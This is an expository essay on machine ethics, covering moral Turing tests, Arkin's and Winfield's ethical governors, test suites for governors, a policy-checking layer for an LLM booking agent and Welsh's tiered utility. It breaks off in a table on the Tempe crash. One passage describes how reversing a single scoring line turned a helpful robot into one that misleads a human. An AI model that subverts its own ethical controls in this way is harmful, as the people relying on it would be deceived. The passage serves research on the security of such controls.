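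It is less clear what the participants preferred. In one pair, both passages condemn a man who robs a passerby at gunpoint, so participants chose between two explanations of the same verdict. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the experiment, attributes the result to style. Whether or not style explains it, a programmer cannot use a preference between explanations to decide which verdict to put in a test.

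Raters' opinions also depend on who they think wrote an answer. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) asked 230 people to judge answers from humans and from GPT-3.5 models. In emotionally charged cases like Footbridge, the raters preferred the models' justifications, but they were less likely to agree with an answer if they suspected a machine had written it.

In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 online evaluators rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine that it was "wrongheaded" to trust the average verdict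 of casual raters over Appiah's. A rater who reads quickly might resist a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that the GPT-4o study has another problem, because the model's training period partly overlapped with the dates of the columns. They ran a similar comparison using 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also recruited academics and clergy as expert judges, alongside business students and members of the public. With the sources hidden, the judges overall preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the result is compatible with no preference.

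In a second experiment, with 642 people, 73% of those who had not yet seen any advice wanted it from a human. Among people who read both pieces of advice with the authors labelled, 53% preferred the human's, compared with 46% of those who read them without labels.

Every model in these studies is now out of date, and newer ones might well get higher ratings. Marcus's objection would still apply, because the ratings measure what readers find convincing, and a convincing adviser can be wrong about whether to leave the patient alone.

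### Imitation hides the reasoning

*Against the moral Turing test* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2016) argues that imitation is a bad basis for judging a machine's morals. A machine can do well on such a test by deceiving its judges or by reaching acceptable answers through bad reasoning. Requiring it to resemble a human may also make it behave less well than it could. The ward robot with a night-time timer and the one with sleep sensors had identical records, so a judge who saw only the records could not have told which robot was better.

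Arnold and Scheutz propose verification as the better standard, with designers representing norms explicitly in the system and making its decisions transparent so that people can see which norms it followed. This would expose the timer, but it would still require an oracle, because someone has to choose the norms. People could see that a transparent robot left the patient alone because of a rule to accept refusals, but her doctor could still ask who chose that rule.

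Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that moral Turing tests examine conversation, while morality is mainly about action. The objection applies strongly to a robot that can describe good care perfectly but still drop a patient. It is weaker for a program that only gives advice, since giving advice is its action.

### Dilemmas without an agreed answer

LaCroix argues that it is a category mistake to treat one response to a moral dilemma as correct and score a machine against it. Philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no clear solution. They vary the details until people's intuitions change, then look for an explanation of the change. On this view, the trolley problem can establish at most that if people have certain intuitions about the cases, a particular principle explains why. The practical danger is that a car company could advertise a vehicle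 as ethical because it scores well on a set of trolley problems.

LaCroix allows that if we had established that utilitarianism, for example, was the correct theory, we could use dilemmas to check whether a machine followed it. Without settling the theory, we can still check whether a machine follows a rule its designer chose. Highstead and colleagues decided that their agent should save the larger number, and used the Switch test to check whether it did. In engineering terms, a dilemma can help to verify that a program meets its designer's specification, but cannot validate the specification, which would mean showing that it is the right one.

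One reply to LaCroix is to restrict the tests to cases on which people agree. The objection has little force against such cases; nobody designed the bedpan case, for example, to be insoluble. The Andersons go further and argue that machines should not make decisions at all where ethicists disagree. They are optimistic that this still leaves machines many decisions, because they expect people to agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

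A robot can still face a case that its tests leave out. Welsh imagines a pregnant fifteen-year-old who asks the household robot whether she should have an abortion. Welsh would have the robot politely decline to help, like the butler in *The Remains of the Day*, and tell her to talk to her mother. This is sensible advice in many homes, but bad advice for a girl who is afraid of her mother. As Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, and keeping machines out of contested areas gives up whatever good they could have done there.

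The restriction also needs a definition of agreement. Requiring only a majority of the five ethicists keeps all 28 GenEth questions, while requiring unanimity removes 11 of them.

A test can also accept a range of answers. When the patient refuses her medicine, the test could pass a robot that accepts her decision and informs a nurse, and also one that first asks whether she would like a reminder later. It would fail a robot that hides the pill in her food, nags her every minute or falsely records that she took it. People who disagree about the best response can often agree on the worst ones, so the test can include many cases that it would have to leave out if it required a single answer.

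The disagreement is then about where the range should end. Some ethicists might accept a second reminder but regard a third as pressure, while others would allow three for a drug that keeps the patient alive. A programmer can avoid some of these arguments by widening the range, but if it is wide enough to satisfy everybody, a robot that does nothing may pass the test.

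## How does an ethical governor work?

Once a developer has decided which responses are acceptable, one way to make the machine produce them is to add an *ethical governor*. This separate component can block or replace actions that the machine's ordinary program proposes, without changing the program itself. On the ward, the program might propose a reminder whenever a medicine is due, and the governor would block the reminder if the patient was asleep.

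Two early designs do this differently. The one by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, checks proposed actions against written rules, while Alan Winfield's uses simulation.

### Arkin's governor for military robots

Arkin and colleagues built their prototype in 2009, with money from the US Army. They wanted armed robots to keep to the laws of war and to the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire in a particular conflict. The governor sits between the robot's controller and its weapons, and it only comes into play if someone has authorised lethal force. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor takes four steps:

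1. **Gather evidence.** It turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into simple statements, such as "the target is identified" or "the target is close to a cultural landmark".
2. **Apply the constraints that forbid.** Each one is a logical condition. For example, one is true when the target is identified and is close to a cultural landmark. If any of these conditions is true, the governor vetoes the attack.
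3. **Apply the constraints that oblige.** These come from the rules of engagement, such as a rule that the robot must engage enemy convoys. If none of them is true, the governor also vetoes the attack.
4. **Check proportionality.** It looks for a way to carry out the attack that does not cause too much harm to bystanders.

If we call the forbidding constraints F and the obliging ones O, an attack gets past step 3 only when

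not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …)

One true prohibition therefore outweighs any number of obligations, and the robot holds its fire if no obligation is true. Leaving out a prohibition is a worse mistake than leaving out an obligation, because the robot may then attack something it should have spared, rather than fail to fire when its commanders wanted it to.

In step 4, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and considers each position from which it could release that weapon. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage from the others, and keeps the least harmful. Then it consults a table that allows more collateral damage for more important targets, from none at the lowest of five levels of military necessity to a high amount at the top. If the damage is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is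 acceptable, it vetoes the attack. The team invented the table's figures for the demonstration. In a real system, someone would have to decide how many bystanders' deaths to accept in order to destroy a convoy, and the governor's logic doesn't help with that decision.

The team tried the governor on a simulated drone whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral inside the zone where the drone was allowed to attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the reason to the drone's planning system. In another, a convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition applied, and the rule about convoys called for an attack. The governor rejected weapon release positions that would have damaged either building, and chose one that would spare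 both but might kill the people in the taxi.

The simulations show that the rules work as intended in these scenarios, but they hardly test step 1. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will eventually identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. If a robot mistakes a wedding party for a column of soldiers, people will die even if the other three steps work correctly. According to *Machine Ethics*, an overview by Winfield, Katina Michael and colleagues, Arkin's governor was the earliest proposal for a practical one, but he did not test it on real robots.

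Arkin told Robohub that the design should also suit service robots, and Welsh extended it to traffic, bars, rescues and contracts.

### Winfield's consequence engine

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave their robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they call a *consequence engine*. In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot simulates each of its possible actions and scores the danger to itself and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

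| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

The robot then applies a short rule. If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the one least dangerous for the person. In this example, it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

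The rule gives the person absolute priority, so the robot would accept its own destruction to reduce her danger from 3 to 2. If she will fall in no matter what the robot does, its actions count as "equally safe" for her, so it protects itself.

The team tested this with small wheeled robots in an arena about two metres across. The hole was virtual. A second robot, which could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, stood in for the human. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real time, so in each half-second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough to look ten seconds ahead for about thirty possible moves.

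When the robot was alone in the arena, it always steered around the hole to its goal. When the human proxy headed for the hole, the robot left its path and drove close enough to trigger the proxy's collision avoidance, which turned the proxy away from the hole every time.

The team then added a second proxy, which started at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield gives the results of 33 runs in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). The robot saved one proxy in 16 runs and both in 3. It saved neither in the other 14, although it had time to save at least one.

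Winfield says that the robot "dithers". The consequence engine starts afresh every half-second and keeps no record of which proxy the robot was heading for. Because the two proxies are in almost equal danger, a tiny change in position can change which one the engine chooses. The robot sets off towards one, turns towards the other, and arrives too late for both. It did better when one proxy happened to start slightly earlier or closer, because the engine detected that proxy's danger first and the robot reached it in time. In three runs, the robot had just enough time left to reach the other one too.

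The robot's lack of memory also helped make the single rescues reliable. The simulation assumes that the proxy will travel in a straight line, which is not quite true, and starting afresh each time corrects the error as the robot gets closer. A robot made to stick to its first choice would still need a way to correct its course.

Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for choosing between the proxies because they thought it should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. This is reasonable for a rule that favours children over adults, for example, but it is hard to imagine an ethicist who would rather lose both people than pick one at random and keep to that choice. A test for this situation could require the robot to save at least one proxy, without specifying which. The robot would have failed that test in 14 of the 33 runs.

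### Tests that block, permit and make the agent act

A governor that blocks everything will pass every test that checks whether it blocks something. A useful test suite needs three kinds of case, which on the ward might be:

- **Must block.** The program proposes a reminder, and the patient is asleep. The governor must stop it.
- **Must permit.** The program proposes the same reminder, and the patient is awake. The governor must let it through.
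- **Must act.** There is smoke, the patient is asleep, and the program proposes to stay silent. The governor must make the robot raise the alarm.

The table shows how some simple governors would do.

| Governor | Must block | Must permit | Must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Permits everything | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Blocks speech to sleeping patients | Passes | Passes | Fails |
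| Does the same, but raises the alarm if there is smoke | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Tests of an ethical governor have to check the robot's final action, not only whether the governor blocked the proposed one. For example, a governor that replaced every proposed action with sounding a fire alarm would stop the robot from giving a sleeping patient a reminder, but the alarm would also wake her.

Only some governors can make an agent act. *Enforcing Machine Ethics* (Slocombe and Dennis, 2021) explains that a governor can veto a prohibited action and leave the program to choose among the others, or it can insist on an obligatory action that the program never proposed. The paper also describes a governor that makes the program search for more options if it rates all the existing ones as too dangerous for a human. Arkin's prototype has constraints that oblige, but they only let through an attack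 that the controller has already proposed, so the drone does not fire if the controller proposes nothing. Most people probably want this from a weapon, but it would be unsuitable for a device that must act in an emergency, such as a smoke alarm.

The governor must block an attack in Arkin's funeral scenario and permit one in his convoy scenario, while in Winfield's single-proxy scenario it must act. The funeral scenario would be more informative if it were paired with one that differed only in placing the same soldiers in an open field. Without that second scenario, a governor that blocked every attack on soldiers on foot would pass both of Arkin's scenarios.

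*Machine Ethics* describes a later governor, developed by Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti, whose main job is to intervene. Their robot monitors a conversation between a patient and a health adviser. It can detect when the patient shouts or gets up to leave, and when the adviser suggests a medicine. If the records show that the patient once reacted badly to that medicine, the robot can warn the adviser. Such a robot also needs must-permit tests, because a robot that interrupted every conversation would pass any test that only checked whether it caught dangerous prescriptions.

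Engineers now build similar layers for AI agents based on language models. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added one to an agent that handles simulated airline bookings. The booking software will carry out any properly written request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Before the agent changes a booking, a few short programs compare the request with the policy and the customer's record, and reject it if it breaks a rule. With four of these checks, a small, older OpenAI model completed 42.0% of its tasks, up from 29.6%.

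The checks varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation check blocked 161 requests, all correctly, but 40 of the 42 requests blocked by the baggage check were ones the agent needed to make. Must-block tests alone could not have revealed these mistaken blocks. Even correct blocks did not always help. In one task, the agent kept running into the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

Reddy and colleagues also chose to let a request go through if a check itself crashes. Arkin's rule instead defaults to inaction, because the robot does not fire without a positive reason. Neither default is right for every machine, since doing nothing is usually the safe choice for a missile but not for a robot in a room full of smoke.

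### Matthias's objection to the word "governor"

Arkin and colleagues took the word "governor" from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the comparison is dangerously misleading.

Matthias's first complaint is that an army, unlike the operator of a steam engine, may benefit from a governor that works badly. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he said that morality is supposed to be impartial, and that impartial rules would sometimes favour the enemy, so the military has no interest in writing them. The code is also secret, so outsiders cannot check that it follows even the official rules. Matthias wants independent third parties to build the moral component under democratic control, with the program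 open to the public.

The problem can also arise outside war. A hospital short of night staff, for example, might prefer a robot that rarely calls a nurse. But judging by Matthias's remedy, this part of the criticism is mostly about who builds and inspects governors, and a better-run project could address it.

Matthias's second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the governor model leaves out conscience and dissent. Watt's governor corrects departures from a set speed. If ethics worked like that, someone would already know the right action, and the only problem would be keeping the machine close to it. But conscience and dissent include deciding that the setting itself is wrong. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr about people in Nazi Germany who saved lives by refusing orders, and about soldiers in the Arab Spring who refused to shoot at their fellow citizens when, he said, a robot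 would have fired.

An ethical governor is meant to stop a robot from carrying out certain orders, but it can stop only those its designers chose to forbid. Under a criminal government, the designers would probably work for the government.

Matthias also accuses Arkin of confusing laws, rules of engagement and moral rules. His example comes from the rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin quotes in a book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects. Another makes enemy aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets, and Matthias reads it as covering airliners too. Arkin's governor could resolve this contradiction if the robot recognised the airliner as civilian, because a prohibition always overrides an obligation. That would make the robot's behaviour consistent, but it wouldn't make the rules moral, and Matthias points out that military officials write them in secret.

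### Should ethics have its own component?

The main argument for a separate component is that people can inspect it. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) put Winfield's approach into an "ethical layer" on a humanoid robot. They argue that checking actions just before the robot performs them works as a fail-safe, and that engineers can examine and even formally verify the layer independently of the rest of the robot. Slocombe and Dennis add that the rest may be a neural network that is very hard to analyse, while the governor can use a few simple rules. Those rules would also be short enough for Matthias's independent inspectors to read easily.

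Vanderelst and Winfield concede that people most likely make moral decisions with the same mental processes they use for other decisions, rather than a separate layer. The robot's layer does not have to resemble a brain, though, because its purpose is to make the robot easier to check.

A more serious difficulty is keeping the governor simple. Slocombe and Dennis compare a governor that forbids all killing with one that might allow one death to save fifty people. The first only has to detect whether an action would kill someone. The second has to assess the wider situation, so it needs much of the same information as the program it checks. If it gets that information from the program, it also gets the program's mistakes. For example, a ward governor that relies on the program to report whether the patient is asleep can fail to stop the program from waking her if the report is wrong.

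A separate component is also an obvious target for an attacker. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this with two humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. The human had to choose between two response buttons without knowing which was correct. The assistant robot knew, and could do nothing, go to either button, or point at either one. It predicted the result of each option and chose the one that was best for the human. It pointed to the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one, and did nothing when the human was already going the right way.

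Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that scored the results. With one change, the robot competed with the human and went to the correct button itself. With another, it pointed to the wrong button whenever the human was heading for the right one, and did nothing when the human was making a mistake. They turned the helpful robot into this last one just by reversing the sign of the score, because the predictions a robot uses to help someone can also be used to hurt them.

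They conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Encrypting the rules would help but probably would not stop a determined attacker. They also advise against letting users adjust a robot's ethics, which would rule out Welsh's idea of letting buyers tick a box to choose a moral code.

The experiment counts less against governors that have less control over the robot's actions. An attacker could turn the assistant against the human because its ethical layer chose what it did. An attacker who took over a governor that could only veto could remove its protection or block a useful action, but could not make the robot do anything its ordinary program had not proposed. Such a governor could not pass the must-act tests, though. As a compromise, the ward governor could be allowed to start only a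 few actions on its own, such as sounding the alarm or calling a nurse. An attacker could still cause false alarms all night, which would be bad for the patients, but much less bad than making the robot give them the wrong pills.

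## How can a program settle a clash between duties?

Arkin's governor always lets a prohibition override an obligation, but a hospital robot needs a more flexible rule. It may have one duty to let a patient sleep and another to give her heart medicine on time, and which should take priority depends on how much a late dose or interrupted sleep would harm her.

A program with only one principle avoids clashes between duties. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes one such program, JEREMY, written by the Andersons and a colleague. It implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best balance of pleasure over pain. Sean Welsh told Bartneck that people who take this approach are trying to solve ethics with "one line of code", and that critics have been finding faults in Jeremy Bentham's version for years.

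The main alternative comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning it holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Ross gave almost no rules for deciding which duty is weightier and left that to judgement.

A programmer has to replace that judgement with something. The Andersons' early program W.D. left the judgement to the user. Tolmeijer and colleagues explain that the user had to enter a value for how far each possible action satisfied or violated each duty. The Andersons' later program MedEthEx worked out a principle from an ethicist's verdicts. Welsh wrote the weighing into the program by hand.

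### Reactive duties

Welsh's program represents a situation with graphs, which are diagrams of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. In the bedpan case, an arrow from "patient" to "human" might show what kind of thing a patient is. Another, from "the robot empties the bedpan" to "the patient is clean", might show cause and effect, and a third might run from "the patient is clean" to "good". The developer can convert these graphs into logical and mathematical statements a computer can process.

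Certain facts then trigger duties, which Welsh calls *reactive duties* and compares to Ross's. For example, the robot has a duty to empty a patient's bedpan when it is full and to fetch a book when a patient asks for one.

Welsh writes the duties in what he calls *deontic predicate logic*. Most deontic logics have an operator for "ought", usually written O. In the standard version, saying that a robot ought to speak and ought not to speak is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Welsh's logic has no "ought" operator. In a logic of this kind, "has a duty to" can be an ordinary relation between a robot and an action. The program can then record without contradiction that the robot has a duty to speak and a duty to stay silent, just as it can record that the robot is standing next to two beds.

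The program decides which duty the robot should carry out by using an ordering outside the logic, written ≻ and read as "is better than". The ordering compares the possible actions, and the best one is the robot's duty all things considered. A developer can change the ordering without rewriting the duties, but checking the logic for errors would not reveal a bad ordering.

### Tiered utility

Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, treat combining moral considerations into a verdict as a typical task in machine ethics. Welsh's method, *tiered utility*, has two parts. *Moral force* is a rough number for how good or bad something is. *Lexical priority*, an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, works like alphabetical order, where "azure" comes before "baby" because A comes before B, whatever letters follow.

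Welsh lists six tiers, presumably from highest to lowest: fairness, autonomy, basic physical needs, basic social needs, exploration and wants. Some of the lower tiers resemble levels in the hierarchy of needs proposed by the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose work Welsh draws on.

If we give each action a score in every tier, the rule is:

a ≻ b if a has the higher score in the first tier where their scores differ

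Suppose one patient needs a bedpan emptied, another has asked for a book, and the robot can do only one task now. The numbers in this and later examples are invented and are not Welsh's. Both actions score zero in the tiers not shown in the table.

| Action | Basic physical needs | Wants | Simple total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the bedpan | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fetch the book | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A program that added up the scores would fetch the book. With tiers, the robot empties the bedpan, because physical needs come before wants. It would do the same even if the trip could bring books to twenty patients and scored 100 for wants. The main attraction of strict priority is that no number of people who want something to read can outweigh one patient's need to have a full bedpan emptied.

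The tiers can't settle a clash between duties in the same tier. Sleep and medicine are both basic physical needs, so the robot has to compare the moral force of the two duties. If waking the patient carries a penalty of 1 and missing her heart medicine carries a penalty of 4, the robot should wake her. If the medicine is a vitamin pill and the penalty for missing it is 0.1, the robot should let her sleep.

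### Switch and Hospital

In both Switch and Hospital, the choice is between one life and five. According to Welsh, the cases differ because the people on the tracks have assumed a risk and the patient the surgeon would kill has not.

In the interview with Bartneck, Welsh mentions assumed risk together with innocence and fairness, so it fits naturally in the fairness tier. In this example, each death carries a penalty of 10 in the tier for physical needs, and throwing the switch or operating carries a penalty of 1. Killing someone who has not assumed the risk carries a penalty of 1 in the fairness tier.

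| Case and action | Fairness | Basic physical needs |
|---|---|---|
| Switch: do nothing | 0 | −50 |
| Switch: throw the switch | 0 | −11 |
| Hospital: do nothing | 0 | −50 |
| Hospital: kill the patient | −1 | −11 |

In Switch, the two actions tie on fairness, so the program moves down to physical needs and throws the switch. In Hospital, they differ on fairness, so the program leaves the patient alone without comparing the number of deaths. It decides Footbridge the same way, because the man on the bridge has not assumed the risk either.

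### Can a trivial unfairness outweigh a large need?

If a program ranks duties in strict tiers, any difference in a higher tier outweighs every difference in the tiers below it. Suppose a robot's program ranks fairness above physical needs. A patient presses the call button because he needs help to sit up, and a minute later a patient across the ward presses hers because she has chest pain. Going to her first is slightly unfair to him, since he called first, so it gets a fairness penalty of 0.001. Going to him first gets a physical-needs penalty of 10, because she may die. The program compares fairness first, so the robot goes to help him sit up. It would do the same if the physical-needs penalty were 10 million.

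Welsh could reply that treating emergencies first is not unfair, and most people would agree. But then whoever decides what counts as unfair has already compared the two patients' needs, so the program no longer settles the clash by itself.

Another solution is to round the scores, since moral force is only approximate. If 0.001 rounds to zero, the actions tie on fairness and the robot goes to the patient with chest pain. Tiers need some rounding, because exact scores would rarely tie, and without ties the lower tiers would hardly ever matter. The developer still has to decide how much unfairness to round away, which is a moral decision.

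It is also easy to get the rounding wrong. Suppose that a developer leaves the scores alone but has the program ignore any difference in fairness of 1 or less. It has to choose between these three plans:

| Plan | Fairness | Basic physical needs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 |

Plan A beats plan B on physical needs because the program ignores their small difference in fairness. B beats C for the same reason. But A and C differ in fairness by 2, which is too large to ignore, so C beats A. Every plan loses to another, so the program has no best action. Rounding each score separately before comparing them avoids this loop.

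A developer could also give up strict priority. *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2014) distinguishes absolute constraints, which hold whatever the consequences, from threshold constraints, which extreme circumstances can override. Kant's absolute ban on lying applied even to a lie that would save an innocent person from a murderer. Strict tiers make fairness similarly absolute.

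To get a threshold, the program could count one unit of unfairness as 1,000 units of physical harm and add everything up. Going to the patient with chest pain would then add 1 for unfairness and prevent a harm of 10, so the robot would go to her. Killing the patient in Hospital would add 1,000 for unfairness, far more than the harm prevented by saving five lives. Both answers seem right, but the program would also kill one patient to save 102 others, which only some people would accept. Someone also has to choose how much harm equals one unit of unfairness, a choice that strict tiers avoid.

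Welsh's moral theory also includes a *floor constraint*, which normally means a minimum that everyone is entitled to. If a floor for physical safety took priority over fairness, the robot would go to the patient with chest pain. But the five dying patients in Hospital are also below any sensible floor, so the program would need some other reason not to save them by killing one other person.

Uncertainty would make strict priority even harder to defend, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of slight unfairness would outweigh certain agony. Welsh's program avoids this difficulty by starting from a complete description of the situation.

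### Was the risk condition chosen to fit the answer?

Welsh probably compared cases to work out how a program should settle clashes between duties. Welsh's 2018 book puts the chapter on physical needs before the one on fairness and autonomy, as one would expect if counting harms came first and the exceptions came later.

This is a good way to find a rule, but the cases that suggested the rule are weak evidence that it is right. The condition does have the advantage of handling both Hospital and Footbridge, unlike a ban on pushing people off bridges.

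Better evidence would come from cases that change only who has assumed a risk, such as Footbridge with a railway worker on the bridge, or Switch with a kidnapping victim tied to the side track. The kidnapping victim has not assumed any risk, so the program would let five people die. The condition would gain support if people's answers changed in the same way, but many who would throw the switch in the usual story would probably still throw it here. The usual story may not mention whether anyone assumed a risk. Highstead and colleagues say only that there are people on the tracks, and readers can answer without asking how they got there.

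The condition is also vague. A patient who has signed a consent form for surgery has assumed a risk of dying on the operating table, so the program could conclude that the patient in Hospital has assumed a risk too. The program has to check whether the patient accepted this particular risk. If a developer keeps refining the definition until the program gives the right answer in Hospital, the definition is also fitted to that answer.

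Assumed risk may also be a matter of degree. When Welsh and Bartneck discussed the pedestrian killed by an Uber car, Welsh said his sympathy would start to run out for someone who crossed a road just past a sharp bend, where drivers could not swerve without going over a cliff.

The law offers some independent support. In many countries, people who freely accept a danger can lose the right to sue if they are hurt, and this rule was not developed to solve the trolley problem. But it mostly concerns who pays for an injury, not who may be killed. Accepting one harm also doesn't permit a different one. For example, a boxer's agreement to be punched doesn't allow a surgeon to take the boxer's kidneys.

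### Triple theory ++

Welsh thinks that the program gives "tentative support" to a moral theory, which he calls *triple theory ++*. It builds on the triple theory of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that three rival theories agree when suitably interpreted. As McNaughton and Rawling explain, Parfit compared them to climbers who take different routes up a mountain and meet at the top:

- *Rule consequentialism* tells people to follow the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them.
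- *Kantianism* tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow.
- *Contractualism*, in T. M. Scanlon's version, tells people to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Welsh's moral force resembles the utility of classical utilitarianism. Welsh takes the test of universal law and the ban on treating people as a "mere means" from Kant, and reasonable rejection and proper motivation from Scanlon. The "++" stands for three additions from Rawls: lexical priority, the floor constraint and a local veil of ignorance. Behind a veil of ignorance, people choose principles without knowing which position they will occupy.

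The argument for the theory is that a program based on it gives the right answers in about 70 test cases. But a developer who keeps changing a program to make it pass will probably succeed, whether or not the theory behind it is true. McNaughton and Rawling make a similar complaint about Parfit's three theories: "of course they agree if they’ve been modified to do so".

Many of the tests could not favour one moral theory over another. Under almost any theory, a robot should empty a bedpan. Hospital is a harder case, but triple theory ++ can explain the verdict in two ways. The surgeon harms someone who has not assumed the risk, and also uses that person as a mere means. Passing the test does not show which explanation is right. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) gives the second explanation for why a Kantian would refuse to push the man in Footbridge.

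The program may fit a rival theory just as well. McNaughton and Rawling reject all three of Parfit's theories. They think an ethical theory needs to cover only the reasons for and against an action, their strength, and what the agent could reasonably be expected to know. They also doubt that reasonable rejection adds anything, because if someone can reasonably reject a principle, the reasons against it must already outweigh the reasons for it. Welsh's reactive duties look a lot like reasons, and their moral force looks a lot like the strength of reasons. McNaughton and Rawling could probably accept much of the program apart from its strict tiers.

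The passed tests show that parts of the theory are precise enough to run on a computer and can give acceptable answers to dozens of cases. Few moral theories have got that far. The tests would support the theory more strongly if its critics wrote new cases and the program passed them without being modified. Welsh could also remove one component at a time and run the tests again. If all 70 still passed without the veil of ignorance, they would not support that part of the theory.

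## What may be stubbed, and what does a passed test then show?

Welsh's program works from a written report of who is on which trolley track, and it passed its test cases that way. In a finished robot, cameras and other software would have to produce the report. Until somebody can build that part, a developer can use a *stub*, a stand-in that returns a fixed answer.

Stubs are common in ordinary software. Abseil's *Test Doubles*, a chapter from Google's book on software engineering, gives the example of an online shop. The shop's payment code rejects expired cards and sends the rest to an outside company to be charged. To avoid charging a real card in every test, the programmer replaces the company with a stub that always replies "payment accepted". Another stub can reply "payment declined". These tests check what the shop does with each reply, but not whether the company will send the right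 one.

In machine ethics, the stub might return "there is a person on the track". The programmer can then test the moral reasoning before there is a camera that recognises people reliably. The stub can also simulate five people in front of a runaway trolley, which would be hard to arrange in a real test.

### "All things represented"

In the interview with Bartneck, Welsh used the name *all things represented* for the condition that the report leaves out nothing relevant. He also makes *closed-world assumptions*, which in logic programming normally mean that anything missing from the report counts as false. If the report leaves out a crowded platform at the end of the side track, the program reasons as if there were no platform.

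A passed test therefore shows that *if the stub's report is true and complete, the decision is right*, assuming that the expected answer was right. If r is the stub's report and D is the reasoning program, the test shows that D(r) is the expected answer. On a real track, sensing software S turns the world w into a report S(w), and the robot does D(S(w)). The test result applies to that decision only if S(w) matches r in everything that D uses. Even then, the decision may be wrong if r omits something that matters, such as the platform.

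The assumption that the sensors report correctly becomes harder to meet as the moral reasoning gets more sophisticated. Suppose the sensors get each fact right 95% of the time, with independent errors. A decision that depends on one fact then has correct input 95% of the time, but one that depends on ten facts has entirely correct input only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Some errors won't change the decision, but a program that considers more aspects of a situation could still pass more tests with stubs and do worse on the track.

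What the stub reports also matters. "There is a person on the track" is reasonable to stub, because people who disagree about ethics can agree on whether it is true. Stubbing "The person on the track is innocent" would supply part of the moral judgement, so it is not reasonable. Welsh's "the agent assumed the risk" falls in between, because it looks like a plain fact but is vague.

Even "there is a person" can hide a moral choice. Real sensors are uncertain, so somebody has to decide how sure they must be before they report a person. Suppose that hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing. If p is the probability that the object is a person, the car should brake when

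p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 1

which means whenever p is above about 0.1%. If hitting a person were only ten times as bad, the threshold would be about 9%. A stub that answers yes or no conceals this choice, while one that reports a probability leaves it to the moral reasoning, where a test can check it.

### The crash in Tempe

Welsh thinks driving is "more a sensing problem than a moral problem". He sees the ethics of driving as little more than avoiding collisions and getting from A to B. But most people brake for a pedestrian and not for a balloon, so the car has to tell the two apart.

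The Uber crash that he discussed with Bartneck shows how a classifier can cause good reasoning to fail. In March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had inferred about her. The table summarises the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
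|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

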